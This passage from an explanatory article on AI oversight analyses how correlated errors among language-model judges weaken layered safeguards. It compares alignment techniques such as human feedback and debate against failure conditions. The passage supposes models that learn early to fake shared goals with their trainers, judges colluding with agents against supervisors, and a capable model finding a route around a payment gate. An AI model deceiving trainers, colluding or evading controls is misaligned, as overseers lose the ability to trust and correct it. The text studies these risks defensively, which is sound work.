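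Neither scoring is right for every owner, because the miss rate depends on what happens to the actions sent for review. If a reviewer refuses 90 percent of the 47 forbidden actions that GPT-5.5 sends for review, about 5 still run. Adding the 8 that GPT-5.5 missed outright gives a miss rate of about 2.3 percent. If nobody reads the requests and the system eventually lets the actions run, the rate is 9.8 percent. If unanswered requests stay blocked, none of the 47 runs, but legitimate work that needs review also stops.

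### Correlated errors among language models

Other studies have found similar overlap when language models check facts or compare answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how to split joint errors into two parts. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

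$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independence predicts, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For Haiku and Opus in Yang's study, the correlation was about 0.43, and the formula gives

$$0.0111 + 0.432 \times 0.0943 \approx 0.052.$$

Nearly four-fifths of their joint misses therefore come from the second term.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on true and false claims. They used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but this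 share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

These models made many errors, so about half of the joint errors came from the first term. Joint error rates ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs, and choosing more accurate models mattered more than choosing models from different families.

Correlation matters much more when the judges are accurate, so an owner with two very good judges has more reason to measure it than one with two poor judges. If two judges each miss one action in a thousand and their misses are independent, they both miss the same action about once in a million. With a correlation of 0.26, they do so about once in 3,800.

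Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two answers. They calculate an effective number of judges from the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206 give

$$\frac{10}{1+9\times0.206} \approx 3.5.$$

The average of their votes is therefore about as reliable statistically as the average from 3.5 independent judges. This measure differs from Yang's, which counts the cases where every safeguard fails. For Haiku and Opus, the formula gives 1.40 instead of 1.32. Yang's measure fits a gate better when any judge can block an action, because a forbidden action then gets through only if all the judges miss it.

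More accurate judges shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different vendors, on 400 pairs of answers. The judges were right 92 percent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. After they added three Gemini models, pairs from different vendors had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

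The leading models shared far fewer errors with smaller open-weight models, with an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different vendors. Adding judges whose errors are more independent can therefore make a vote worse if those judges are also less accurate. On a second set of questions, about safety, the larger group did better, with 71.3 percent against 68.0.

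Adding judges to a panel soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. If the average correlation stayed at 0.39, adding more judges could not raise that number above $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such question. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. Kohli defined the right answer as the one that most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed about many of the questions, so some of these errors may reflect unclear questions. But Kohli also found about two effective judges in a task of choosing the better answer.

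Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These are older models, and predicting events is a different task from judging actions.

Two earlier studies suggest that the overlap grows as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Using a model from a different vendor may therefore reduce the overlap somewhat, but the newer results for leading models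 suggest that most of it remains.

The problem also affects testing. Ghanem writes that "independence is the resource that defence in depth spends", and warns about software built, defended and tested by similar models. If the model that writes a gate's rules overlooks currencies, a similar model may make the same mistake when it writes the tests.

An owner can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that labels both true must be wrong about one, so two models that do this for the same pair must share an error. The owner of the payments assistant could ask two judges whether an email contains personal information, and separately whether it contains none.

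This check gives only a minimum for the number of joint errors. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of these they also both accept the true claim. The check finds the 6 contradictions. In the other 4, at least one model gives a consistent but wrong answer, which the check cannot distinguish from a correct one. In tests, the check found 5 to 78 percent of joint errors, depending on the dataset and how the researchers read the models' verdicts.

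### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Judges and gates check what a model proposes. Alignment techniques try to make the model want to behave well, or at least behave as if it did. Dung and Mai examined whether seven of these techniques could fail under the same conditions:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses another model to rate the answers according to written principles.
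- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- Debate trains models to argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and changes patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains the world and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

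They considered seven conditions. Developers may be unwilling to pay for safety. AI may advance very far or very suddenly. A model may learn early in training to pretend that it shares people's goals. Several AI systems may collude against their supervisors. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may cause harmful behaviour on other tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Checking work may be about as hard as doing it. Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

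In the table, "yes" means that the condition could make the technique fail:

| Technique | High cost | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking is hard | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
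| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques are easy to add to current training methods, but five conditions could defeat all three. For example, a model that has already learned to deceive might produce answers that satisfy human raters, an AI rater and a weaker supervisor. Using all three techniques would then help much less than expected from their separate failure rates.

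Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because only bad generalisation could defeat both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, though it is still unclear whether debate works in practice. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in the table, but their high cost may discourage companies from using them.

Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and some entries in their table are debatable even by their own account. The table lists deception and collusion as not being problems for iterated amplification, but they write in the text that both could occur. They also treat extreme progress as a possible cause of failure for Scientist AI in the text, while the table marks this as unclear.

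A "yes" also doesn't indicate how likely a condition is, and two techniques with the same weakness won't always fail together. Suppose early deception has a 10 percent chance of occurring, and each of two techniques fails independently in half of those cases and never otherwise. Both then fail 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a single technique.

Dung and Mai argue that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if its weaknesses differ from those of the current safeguard. Suppose the current safeguard fails 1 percent of the time. One new technique fails only 5 percent of the time overall, but it fails in half of the cases where the current safeguard does, so the chance that both fail is 0.5 percent. Another fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the current safeguard, so the chance that both fail is 0.2 percent. Yang's rules are a real example, since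 they missed more than Haiku on their own but added much more to Opus.

Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm a badly aligned model can do, but they consider these controls promising additions because they differ so much from the techniques in the table. For example, a working payment gate blocks transfers above the cap even if the model has deceived its trainers or its good behaviour fails in a new situation. Gates could still be a problem because they block some legitimate work. Extreme progress could also defeat a gate, if a much more capable model finds a route around it that its builders overlooked.

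A judge offers less protection against the conditions in the table, especially if it is a copy of the agent's model. It could collude with the agent or misunderstand a new situation in the same way the agent does.
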